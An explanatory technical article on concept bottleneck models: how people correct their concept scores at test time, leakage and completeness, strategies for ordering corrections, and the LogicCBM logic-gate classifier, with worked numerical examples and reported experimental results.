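# Correcting wrong and misleading concepts in concept bottleneck models

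## What a concept bottleneck model is and what it means to correct one

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that works in two steps. It first scores a list of concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "hooked beak" or "striped chest". It then predicts the class from those scores alone. An ordinary neural network goes from pixels to class through layers of unnamed numbers, so a person who doubts the answer has no intermediate step to check. In a concept bottleneck model, that person can read the concept scores, overwrite one that is wrong, and see whether the predicted class changes.

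In 2009, before the approach had its current name, systems already recognised faces and animals from named attributes, but networks that went directly from image to answer soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They took an existing image network, resized one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match its concept. One of their models grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 10 clinical findings, such as bone spurs. Another identifies bird species in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. They used 112 of the dataset's 312 labelled attributes as concepts.

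Correcting a concept bottleneck model means overwriting a concept score with its true value at test time, which the literature calls an intervention. Corrections are practical because many people can tell the colour of a wing without knowing the species. They are also useful for diagnosis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats the response to corrections as an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. If predictions improve as true values replace predicted ones, that is some evidence that the "hooked beak" score plays roughly the same role in the model as a hooked beak does in an ornithologist's reasoning. If they do not improve, something is wrong, and there are several possible causes.

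### The two parts and the scores between them

The concept detector g takes an image x and returns a score for each of k concepts. The class predictor f takes those scores and returns a class, so the full prediction is f(g(x)). The k scores are called a bottleneck because f receives no other information about the image.

This arrangement allows a corrected concept to change the predicted class. Many other networks predict concepts as a second output alongside the class. Koh and colleagues point out that overwriting a concept in such a network does not affect the class, because the class is not computed from the predicted concepts.

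A correction changes a number inside the model and doesn't imply that the concept causes the outcome in the world. Suppose swelling often accompanies severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still make its predicted arthritis grade more accurate, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis.

For each concept, the detector computes a real number, the logit, and a sigmoid function converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. A soft model passes this probability or the logit to the class predictor, while a hard model passes only 0 or 1. The easiest way to get a 0 or 1 is to threshold the probability at 0.5. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead average the class prediction over the possible combinations of zeros and ones, weighting each combination by its predicted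 probability.

If a model represents a concept as a probability, a person can correct it by setting it to 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Logits are harder to correct because the sigmoid reaches 0 and 1 only at infinity. For their bird models, Koh and colleagues therefore set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They suspected that this ad hoc choice made corrections less effective.

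### Training

Each training image needs a class label y and a true value c for every concept. At test time the model needs neither. The standard loss adds a penalty for wrong classes to a weighted penalty for wrong concepts:

L = L_class(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors relative to class errors. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels lose their influence on training and the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a middle layer of k units. With a small λ, training can push the concept scores away from their true values wherever that improves class prediction. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds.

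Joint training minimises this whole loss at once. Sequential training fits the detector g first and then fits the class predictor f on g's scores, so f can adapt to the errors g tends to make. Independent training fits g on the images and f on the true concept values, and combines them only afterwards. On the birds, joint training gave the wrong species for 19.9% of test photographs, sequential training for 24.3% and independent training for 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

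The training regimes also differ in how well they prepare f for corrections. A correction feeds true values into f, but f learns from true values only in independent training. In the other two regimes, it learns from predicted scores, which generally have a different distribution.

### One correction with numbers

The simplest class predictor computes a total for each class, a weighted sum of the concept scores. A softmax function then turns the totals into probabilities by raising e to the power of each total and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak, which may go from "crow" to "raven" when its size changes from medium to large. The following scores and weights, for a model given a photograph of a raven, are invented for illustration.

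| Concept | Predicted score | True value | Weight for crow | Weight for raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black plumage | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| black beak | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| large size | 0.2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The total for crow is 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 3.9. The total for raven is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 3.2. The softmax gives crow 67% and raven 33%, so the model wrongly predicts crow. Someone who can see that the bird is large then changes "large size" from 0.2 to 1. The total for crow falls to 2.3, the total for raven rises to 5.6, and the probability of raven rises to 96%.

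Suppose the person had instead corrected the beak, from 0.8 to its true value of 1. That adds 0.4 to crow and only 0.2 to raven, so the probability of raven drops from 33% to 29%. The prediction gets worse even though the correction was accurate. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intervention harm" for corrections that raise a model's expected error.

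The example also shows that correcting one concept typically leaves the others unchanged in these models. Real concepts are correlated. Park (2026) observes in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat as well. But the standard model treats concepts as independent given the image, so correcting the crown does not update the throat. Park's model and some earlier ones add a mechanism that updates related concepts when one is corrected.

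### Three faults and their repairs

The model classified the raven as a crow because its detector gave the wrong score for size. Correction is best suited to this kind of fault, a mispredicted concept, but it fixes the result for only one photograph. The detector has not changed and may well misjudge the next large bird. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes storing past corrections and reapplying them to similar images. A lasting repair requires better training for the detector.

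A concept can be scored correctly and still lead the model to the wrong class. Suppose the example has a fourth concept, "standing on grass", and most crows in the training photographs stood on lawns, so f learned a weight of 4 for crow and 0 for raven. The raven in the photograph does stand on grass, and the detector correctly scores the concept as 1. Even after someone corrects the size, crow totals 6.3 against 5.6 for raven, so the model still answers "crow". "Standing on grass" is misleading here because it pushes the prediction towards the wrong class. It is also spurious, because it goes with crows in the training data without being part of what makes a bird a crow. Falsely entering 0 would give the right answer for this bird, but the weight would still be wrong for other birds. The proper repair is to change the class predictor, by reducing the weight or removing the concept. *Post-hoc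 Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) makes the same distinction between fixing the prediction for a single input and editing the model for all of them.

The remaining fault is a missing concept. If the model loses "large size" and "standing on grass" and has only plumage and beak, crows and ravens have the same true values, 1 and 1. With every concept correct, the totals are then always 5 for crow and 3 for raven, so the model classifies every raven as a crow. Neither correcting concepts nor changing the weights can separate the two species. The only way to do so without giving concepts false values is to add a concept that distinguishes them.

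Steinmann and colleagues first sort errors by whether the concept detector or the class predictor failed. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021) turn a similar division into a procedure in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*. A person first checks whether the model's concepts include a subset good enough to determine the image's class. The class predictor's weights need correcting if such a subset exists, and the concepts need correcting if it doesn't.

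If someone sets every concept to its true value and the class is still wrong, mispredicted concepts cannot be the whole explanation. The cause could also be a misleading concept, a missing concept, or a class predictor that was never trained on exact zeros and ones, and corrections alone cannot distinguish between these.

### Leakage and completeness

A score of 0.8 for "black beak" can carry more information than that a black beak is probably there. Leakage is information in the concept scores about the class, or about other concepts, beyond what the true concept values carry. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true values don't distinguish them. But the detector may score fur slightly above tail when the image shows a cat, say 0.97 and 0.94, and tail slightly above fur when it shows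 a dog. The class predictor can then tell cats from dogs by comparing the two scores.

Joint training favors this arrangement because the small distortions add little to the concept loss but greatly reduce the class loss. A person reading the scores would notice nothing odd, since all of them correctly indicate fur and a tail. But if that person corrects "fur" to exactly 1 on a photograph of a dog, fur becomes higher than tail, which is the code for a cat. In a hard model both scores would have been 1 from the start, so this code could not exist.

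The cat and dog example depends on a poor choice of concepts. A concept set is complete when the true values of its concepts are enough to determine the class. Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced the term in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) to measure how much of a trained network's behaviour a set of concepts could account for. In their example, each concept is present or absent with equal chance, independently of the others, and the class is the exclusive or (XOR) of all the concepts, meaning it is true when an odd number are present. Knowing all but one of the concepts allows no better than chance prediction of the class. Adding the last concept takes the completeness score from 0 to 1, so completeness need not grow steadily with the number of concepts.

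Later papers define completeness in terms of information, in two slightly different ways. Verghese and colleagues call a concept set incomplete if any uncertainty about the class remains once the concepts are known, H(Y | C) > 0. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a set complete if the image would add almost no information about the class beyond what the concepts provide, I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. The definitions differ when the class depends on something that no image shows. The concept set is then incomplete under the first, stricter definition, but it can still be complete under the second because the image lacks the missing information too.

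An incomplete set of concepts makes leakage more likely. If the true concept values are not enough to determine the class, a soft model can reach high accuracy only by encoding the missing information in some other way.

### Variants

Several later designs change part of this scheme. Hard models, also called Boolean models, pass only zeros and ones to the class predictor, which usually makes them less accurate.

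Label-free models are trained without human concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that distinguish each class. They then trained a concept layer to agree with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The resulting concept scores are similarities on a continuous scale, so it is less clear what the "true value" in a correction should be. Post-hoc models add concepts to an already trained network, with each concept defined by example images or a text description.

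Many of these models also use a linear map for both steps, and two linear maps in a row amount to one. Given enough concepts, the class predictor can then undo the concept layer and work from the original image features. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts of such a model with random strings of letters and still got more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. High accuracy in such a model is therefore no evidence that its concept names mean anything.

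Concept embedding models give each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the concept's predicted probability. If the model predicts 0.1 and a person corrects it to 1, the "present" vector alone replaces the mixture of one tenth "present" and nine tenths "absent". The network computes both vectors from the image, so even a corrected concept's vector can contain other information about the image.

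Finally, some models have an extra unlabelled channel that carries information from the image to the class predictor alongside the named concepts. Their names include hybrid, residual and side-channel models. The channel makes up for an incomplete concept set, but Koh and colleagues noted in 2020 that it may also carry information about a concept that someone has corrected, and that the correction does not change this information.

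## The first correction experiments, and how to choose which concept to correct

Koh and colleagues tested corrections by having a program, rather than people, supply the true concept values from the test labels. Most later experiments do the same, and many report the result as a correction curve, which plots error or accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. A steeper curve means a person would have to make fewer corrections.

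### Knees and birds

The knee models predict a severity grade from 0 to 3, so Koh and colleagues measured error as the root mean square difference between predicted and true grades. Before any correction, the error was 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with sequential or joint training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network.

The order of corrections was the same for every X-ray. To choose the order, they corrected each of the 10 clinical findings on its own in a validation set and ranked the findings by how much the grades improved. Correcting only the top two at test time cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all 10 corrected, the independently trained model had the lowest error, although its error had been slightly higher than that of the other two models before any corrections. Its class predictor had learned from the true values of the findings.

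In the knee experiments, replacing predicted concepts with the true ones slightly raised the test error of a joint model trained with a concept weight λ of 0.01 instead of 1. The low weight had let the model's scores diverge from the findings they were named after, so the true values were poor substitutes for them. It was less clear why a linear class predictor gained less from corrections than a three-layer one, since the two had been about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues concluded that accuracy on classes and concepts is not enough to predict how well a model will respond to corrections.

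For the birds, they corrected concepts in 28 groups. A single answer about wing colour, for example, sets all the wing-colour concepts at once. They corrected the groups in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the photograph, and they had to correct several groups to produce a large gain. The independently trained model again improved most. The joint model, which had the lowest error before correction, did not improve.

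This failure may have come from the ad hoc percentile values, which the corrections had to rely on because the joint model's class predictor used logits. The team trained another joint model with the same λ that passed on probabilities instead. Corrections helped this model, although its error before correction was higher, at 22.4% instead of 19.9%. A weak response to corrections can therefore come from how they are entered, as well as from what the score represents.

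### Choosing the next concept

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways of choosing which concept to correct next. The simplest is to pick the most uncertain one, meaning the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. But an uncertain concept may have little bearing on the class, so another rule estimates how far a correction would move the class prediction. Nobody knows the true value in advance, so the rule considers both possibilities and weights them by the model's own probability ĉ for the concept:

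expected change = (1 − ĉ) · D(p₀ ‖ p) + ĉ · D(p₁ ‖ p)

Here p is the current set of class probabilities, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities there would be if the concept were set to 0 or 1. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

The two rules select different concepts to correct for the raven from the previous section, which the model mistook for a crow. The last column of the table is for a later rule, explained below.

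| Concept | Predicted score | Distance from 0.5 | Expected change | Potential gain for raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black plumage | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| black beak | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| large size | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 2.4 |

Beak and size are equally uncertain, so the first rule ranks them equally, although correcting the beak makes the prediction worse. Expected change ranks size clearly higher, because the model predicts that the bird is probably not large, but if it is, correcting size changes the prediction completely.

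On CUB, Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the error when they picked concepts at random, but only 12 when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first. When they corrected whole groups of concepts, they needed 11 of the 28 groups with random selection and 7 with selection by uncertainty. They report that in some settings, a well-chosen order cut the error to less than a tenth of what random corrections left after the same number of steps. Sharing a budget of corrections across many photographs, so that hard ones received more, worked better than giving each photograph the same number.

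No rule was best everywhere. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs that doctors labelled with concepts, expected change came out ahead, but its advantage over random choice was smaller. A rule that picked the concept with the largest error did exceptionally well on every dataset, but it can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the true values in advance.

Expected change takes more computation because it runs the class predictor twice for each concept. With 112 concepts, it needs 226 runs, including two extra ones. Shin and colleagues timed a run at 0.03 milliseconds, so the whole calculation takes about 7 milliseconds. A person needs about 0.7 seconds to label one concept, according to the times recorded in CUB, so the computation is easily justified if it saves even one correction.

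Correcting concepts in a good order can't supply information that the concepts lack. In artificial data where the concepts determined the class, correcting all of them brought the error to zero. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the concepts from the model, about 13% error remained. On SkinCon, the error was still around 29% after all the corrections, and with sequential or joint training the corrections raised the error.

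### Ranking by potential gain and by combinations

Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, rank concepts by potential gain. This multiplies how strongly the class output depends on a concept by how far the concept's score is from its target value:

gain = |∂f/∂c| · |c* − ĉ|

With a linear class predictor, the first factor is the concept's weight for the true class. The target c* is 1 if that weight is positive and 0 otherwise. For the raven, size has a gain of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and ranks first by a wide margin. On bird, skin and everyday-object images, correcting concepts in order of gain fixed wrong predictions with fewer corrections than ordering them by weight alone.

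The formula in this comparison uses the true class, but someone who already knows that the bird is a raven doesn't need the model to identify it. The target values also come from the classifier's weights, so a "correction" may set a concept to a value that is false of the photograph. The method is more useful for finding afterwards which concept changes would have produced the right answer, a use that Zhang and colleagues also propose. Even then, the linear version ignores the competing classes. It gives the raven's beak a positive gain of 0.2, but correcting the beak adds twice as much to the total for crow.

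All these rules score concepts one at a time. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead select small combinations. They first train a set of shallow decision trees to imitate the class predictor, using concepts rounded to 0 or 1. Each tree branches on up to three concepts in turn, then adds an amount to each class's total score. If these amounts vary widely between classes, a mistake in one of the tree's concepts could change the predicted class, whereas similar amounts hardly affect it. For each image, the method therefore ranks the trees by this variation, and a person checks the concepts along the image's path through the top-ranked tree.

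Shen and colleagues corrected the same linear model in different orders, and following the trees' recommendations led to much higher accuracy than ranking concepts by the linear model's weights. They also used the trees as the class predictor. Before correction, the trees were less accurate than the linear model on CUB (75.9% against 79.8%), but they overtook it after three corrected combinations, or up to nine concepts. On TravelingBirds, a version of CUB with different backgrounds at test time, one combination was enough. The comparison between the two class predictors doesn't isolate the benefit of combinations, because the trees received exact zeros and ones while the linear model received the percentile values that had already caused problems for Koh and colleagues.

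### True values that come from the species

The bird experiments depend heavily on how the true concept values are defined. CUB's original labels came from crowdworkers who often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow received it. Correcting a concept then means copying an entry from a table with one row per species. Shin and colleagues reached 0% error on CUB after correcting every concept, but this mainly shows that the class predictor can tell the table's 200 rows apart.

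When they used the labels of the individual photographs instead, most of the benefit disappeared. Corrections in random order or by uncertainty didn't reduce the error at all. Even the rule that always picked the most inaccurate score helped less than before, and after about 10 corrections the error began to rise. The black tern shows how this can happen. Most photographs of the species have the label "black underparts", but some of the birds have white underparts. A model trained on the majority labels recognises a white-bellied tern more reliably if someone enters "black", even though that is false of the bird.

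Hidden body parts caused a separate problem. If a wing was out of view, the usual procedure set all its colour concepts to 0, as though the wing had no colour. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so the corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose to more than seven times its starting value.

The large gains on CUB therefore hold for a corrector who never makes a mistake and who answers according to the species, even when the individual bird looks different. Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic for these reasons. A later section covers the mistakes that real people make.

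### Letting one correction update other concepts

Related concepts often go wrong together. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a yellow warbler, a bird that is yellow all over. If a person tells the model that the bird's main colour is yellow, a yellow crown should become more likely too. A standard model leaves the crown unchanged because of the independence assumption from the previous section:

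p(body, crown | image) = p(body | image) · p(crown | image)

Therefore, p(crown | image, body) = p(crown | image). Suppose the photograph is dark and the model gives "yellow body" and "yellow crown" a probability of 0.3 each. Correcting "yellow body" to 1 leaves "yellow crown" at 0.3, so the person has to correct it separately.

Park's model, the most recent of several that address this, sorts images into hidden groups that stand for typical combinations of concepts. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose the model gives a 25% chance that the bird belongs to a "mostly yellow" group. A yellow body and a yellow crown each have a probability of 0.9 in that group and 0.1 outside it. Both concepts then start at 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, as before. Once the person confirms the yellow body, Bayes' rule raises the chance of the yellow group to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075) = 75%. The probability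 of a yellow crown rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so one correction has fixed both concepts.

The stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues represents the same relationship with a multivariate normal distribution over the concept logits. For two concepts, correcting the first moves the expected logit of the second by

change in second logit = (covariance of the two / variance of the first) × change in first logit

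With equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, raising the body's logit by 3 raises the crown's by 2.4. If the crown's logit started at −0.85, a probability of 30%, it ends at 1.55, or about 82%.

This makes it harder to choose a corrected logit. If the model's logit for "yellow body" is already above the 95th percentile, setting it to that percentile lowers it, which moves the crown's logit in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore search for a value that makes the true answer as likely as possible, while keeping it on the correct side of the original prediction and within a plausible range. They report that this made corrections significantly more effective on artificial data and on photographs. Park's update needs no such search, and in Park's tests, which included the stochastic model, it gave the most effective corrections on all four datasets.

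Propagation can also be added to a finished model. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) train a small extra network that takes the concept scores after each correction and revises only those that nobody has corrected yet. The network learns from simulated sequences of corrections. On CUB, a sequentially trained model reached 93.9% accuracy with every concept corrected. The extra network reduced the number of corrections needed to reach that accuracy from 24 to about 16. On a dataset of 50 animal species, it reduced the number needed to reach 98% from 19 to 12.

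Part of this saving came from choosing better concepts to correct. Once the network has updated its prediction for the crown, that prediction is no longer uncertain, and the person can correct an unrelated concept next. When Singhi and colleagues kept choosing concepts by their original uncertainty, the gains were much smaller. Propagation also did little for a model of celebrity faces with only a few noisy concepts. The model's accuracy stayed below 38% even with all of them corrected.

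More accurate concepts don't always lead to more accurate class predictions. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) trains networks to give a low "energy" to combinations of image, concepts and class that fit together. To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and class with the lowest total energy. After a correction, it holds the corrected concept fixed and finds new values for the rest. Even without corrections, this model got all 112 concepts right for 71.3% of the CUB photographs, compared with 36.4% for a standard model. It remained more accurate on concepts as corrections were added, but its class accuracy after corrections was lower than the standard model's.

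Xu and colleagues attribute this to the standard model's strict bottleneck, where a few true values can strongly affect the class. In their own model, the class also depends directly on the image, and a correction does not change that part of the evidence. A model can therefore respond weakly to correction even when its concept predictions are unusually accurate.

Propagation also makes a strong response harder to interpret. If correcting the body colour fixes the species, the body score may have mattered to the class predictor, or the correction may have worked only by changing the crown score. Testing whether a score means what its name suggests requires holding the other scores fixed, as a standard model does. Propagation can also introduce errors. The Kentucky warbler has a yellow breast but a black crown, so if a model has mostly seen all-yellow birds, correctly setting the breast to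 yellow could make the crown score wrong.

### Reusing corrections on other images

Steinmann and colleagues propose a memory that spreads a correction to other images, whereas propagation spreads it to other concepts of the same image. For each past mistake, the memory stores the concept detector's internal representation of the image and the corrections that a person made. When a new image arrives, the system finds the closest stored mistake and applies the same corrections only if the distance is below a threshold. The threshold is as large as it can be without lowering accuracy on the training data.

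The experiments compared the memory with fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the corrected examples. Besides birds, they used handwritten digits, with the digit as the concept and odd or even as the class. One version of the digit data left out 95% of the training examples of the digit 9, and another gave the digits misleading colours.

| Test | Class accuracy without memory | With memory | After fine-tuning |
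|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, altered photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits with few nines | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The memory always improved on the original model, but fine-tuning did better in two of the three tests. On the bird photographs that the memory selected for correction, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. That test was fairly easy, because the stored corrections came from the same photographs before Steinmann and colleagues blurred them, changed their colours or added noise. It shows that the memory can match an altered photograph to the original, but not that it can detect the same mistake on a different bird.

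The memory can also help choose which images a person should check, because an image that resembles several past mistakes is likely to be another one. On ordinary CUB photographs, this method found errors only slightly better than looking for low confidence in the predicted class. Its advantage was larger when each species' training photographs had a coloured patch in the corner that was missing at test time. The team then combined this method with Shin and colleagues' expected-change rule for selecting concepts. Correcting 10 of the 28 concept groups gave about 60% of the greatest possible improvement, and corrections beyond the 19th group added almost nothing.

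These results also assume that every stored correction is right. In a standard model, a mistaken correction spoils one prediction, but a model with a memory can repeat the mistake on every similar image. Unlike fine-tuning, a memory keeps each correction as a separate entry, so a person who discovers the mistake can delete that entry.

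## LogicCBM: a classifier that combines concepts with learned logic gates

In most of the models so far, a concept's weight for a class stays the same whatever the other concepts are. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is too rigid, and gives the example of the arctic fox, whose fur is either white or brown depending on its surroundings. The paper's model, LogicCBM, adds a logic layer between the concepts and the classes. Each unit combines two concepts with an operation such as AND, OR or XOR. The result, such as "white fur XOR brown fur", is called a predicate, and each class has weights for predicates instead of concepts.

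### What a weighted sum cannot express

Suppose a model has to separate arctic foxes from all other animals using only white fur and brown fur. It computes w · white + b · brown + c and answers "arctic fox" if the total is above zero. To express "white or brown but not both", the model would need the following totals.

| White fur | Brown fur | Total | Required total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | w + c | above 0 |
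| 0 | 1 | b + c | above 0 |
| 0 | 0 | c | below 0 |
| 1 | 1 | w + b + c | below 0 |

The first two totals add up to w + b + 2c, and so do the last two. These equal sums would need opposite signs, so no choice of weights works. An XOR predicate is 1 in the first two rows and 0 in the others, so a single positive weight on it is enough.

With more than two classes, the problem can disappear. For example, if the animals with neither colour are all seals and those with both are all dogs, the fox can have a constant total of 0.5, the dog a total of white + brown − 1, and the seal a total of 1 − white − brown. The fox then has the highest total only when exactly one colour is present. If no animal in the dataset is both white and brown, a plain OR is enough, which a weighted sum can express. Whether a real dataset needs XOR therefore depends on which other classes it contains.

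### From concept scores to classes

LogicCBM uses the same concept detector as a standard model, which gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. The first new step is to pair the concepts. In the original design, each unit of the logic layer has a learned weight for every concept and takes the two concepts with the highest weights. Vemuri and colleagues found that random pairs worked equally well and used them because they need less computation. Their CUB model has 250 units for 312 concepts.

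The next step applies logical operations to each pair. Two inputs that are true or false have four possible combinations, and an operation assigns true or false to each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 operations. They include trivial ones, such as "always true" and "copy the first input". Ordinary logic gates accept only 0 and 1, and their output jumps between the two, so gradient descent cannot train a network made of them. LogicCBM uses the solution of Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, who wanted very fast classifiers rather than explanations. They replaced each gate with a formula that gives the probability of a true result if the two inputs are independent events. For a pair with scores a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, four of the gates give:

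| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | ab | 0.18 |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | 0.92 |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | 0.74 |
| a IMPLIES b | 1 − a + ab | 0.28 |

The independence assumption doesn't hold for the fox, because its fur is either white or brown, never both. If a photograph is so dark that the two colors are equally likely, both scores are 0.5. The XOR should still be close to 1, but the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

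Each unit also has 16 learned weights, one per gate, which are positive and add up to 1. The unit multiplies each gate's result by its weight and outputs the largest product:

ẑ = max over i of gᵢ · zᵢ(a, b)

Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.6 for XOR and 0.3 for OR, and the other 14 gates share the remaining 0.1. For the scores above, XOR contributes 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.44 and OR contributes 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.28, so the output is 0.44.

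Petersen and colleagues instead train each unit to output the weighted average of all 16 gates, then keep only the gate with the highest weight. Most units had converged to one gate by the end of training, and on handwritten digits, removing the other gates changed accuracy by less than 0.1%. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) still uses this form. Because LogicCBM takes a maximum, the gate that determines the output can change from image to image.

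Finally, a linear map and a softmax turn the predicates into class probabilities, as a standard model does with concepts. The training loss is also standard, with the concept-loss weight written as α instead of λ and set to 0.01 on CUB. The logic layer has 250 units with 16 gate weights each, and a linear map connects these units to the 200 species. Together they have 54,000 weights, fewer than the 62,400 in a linear map from 312 concepts to 200 species.

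### Accuracy

Vemuri and colleagues compared LogicCBM with several other concept models on the image datasets CUB, AwA2 and CIFAR-100. AwA2 has 85 concepts and 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 small images in 100 everyday classes but no concept labels, so a language model supplied 925 concepts. The results below are validation accuracies, averaged over three training runs for LogicCBM and the standard model.

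| Model | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model (linear class predictor) | 75.20% | 88.81% | 55.39% |
| Small neural network as class predictor | 72.63% | 89.15% | 65.00% |
| Hard model | 63.57% | 82.97% | 47.40% |
| Label-free model | 74.29% | 89.76% | 65.16% |
| LogicCBM | 81.13% | 90.04% | 68.46% |

LogicCBM came first on all three, although its lead on AwA2 was small. On a fourth dataset, SUN, which has more than 500 kinds of scene, it only matched the standard model, at about 85%.

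Rules like the fox's can't explain the gains on AwA2 and CIFAR-100. In both datasets, every image of a class has the same true concept values, so the labels can't distinguish white foxes from brown ones. A linear class predictor is also sufficient when each class has a fixed list of values and no two lists are the same. It can give a class a weight of +1 for each concept the class has, −1 for each concept it lacks, and a constant equal to the number it lacks. The total then counts how many concepts agree with the class's list, so the correct class always has the highest total.

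The 13-point gain on CIFAR-100 must therefore come from something else, such as better handling of wrong scores, easier training, or leakage. The standard model was also a weak baseline there. The label-free model, which also predicts the class with a linear map, came within about 3 points of LogicCBM.

On CUB, the labels do vary between photographs of one species, so a rule with XOR could help. The neural network in the second row can also express XOR, yet it did worse than the linear predictor, so being able to express such rules is not enough. The joint model of Koh and colleagues, which also had a linear class predictor, had already reached 80.1% with species-level labels. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that better concept labels can matter about as much as the logic layer.

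The logic layer can also improve a model that has already been trained. Vemuri and colleagues attached it to a standard model as a second class predictor and continued training with both predictors' losses. Accuracy rose from 75.20% to 79.21% on CUB and from 55.39% to 65.89% on CIFAR-100. Some of this gain could come from the extra training alone.

### Changing the gates, pairs and layers

Vemuri and colleagues also varied the parts of the logic layer. Some of these comparisons use a single CUB run with 81.55% accuracy as the baseline, instead of the average of 81.13%.

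| Version | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 gates, random pairs, one layer | 81.13% | 90.04% | 68.46% |
| 8 gates | 63.32% | 86.39% | 59.45% |
| Pairs of correlated concepts | 80.38% | 90.14% | 65.28% |
| Two layers | 77.62% | 89.39% | 67.48% |
| Three layers | 58.76% | 86.3% | 67.67% |

The 8-gate version kept AND, OR, the two constants, the two inputs and their negations. Vemuri and colleagues conclude that a diverse set of gates is important. But the reduced model did far worse on CUB than the standard model with no gates, which is odd because it could have come close to the standard model by copying concepts. It could even have built an XOR, since a XOR b equals a + b − 2(a AND b) and the linear map can compute that sum from three predicates. The drop probably has more to do with how well the smaller set trains, or with how much 250 random pairs can cover, than with what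 eight gates can express.

The pairing result is surprising because the model is meant to find relationships between concepts. AwA2's 85 concepts form 3,570 possible pairs, and the model has only 60 units. If the pairs are drawn uniformly, the chance that "white" and "brown" are paired is under 2%. With 250 independently drawn pairs on CUB, about a fifth of the 312 concepts would not appear in any pair, so correcting one of them could not change the predicted species. Vemuri and colleagues suggest that random pairs work because the layer has enough redundancy and later training adapts to whatever pairs it has. That accounts for the accuracy, but it also means that a pair's presence in the model is not evidence that the two concepts are related.

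Stacking layers allows predicates with three or more concepts. However, the three-layer CUB model had only 60 units per layer, so it had to separate 200 species with 60 predicates. Reducing the number of units also lowered accuracy in single-layer models, most of all on CUB. On CIFAR-100, where the last of three layers still had 150 units for 100 classes, accuracy fell by just over one point. The CUB result therefore doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from depth and how much from having fewer units. Depth does have a drawback in such networks, since stacked soft gates weaken the gradients that reach the early layers, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes.

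### Tests where the true rule is known

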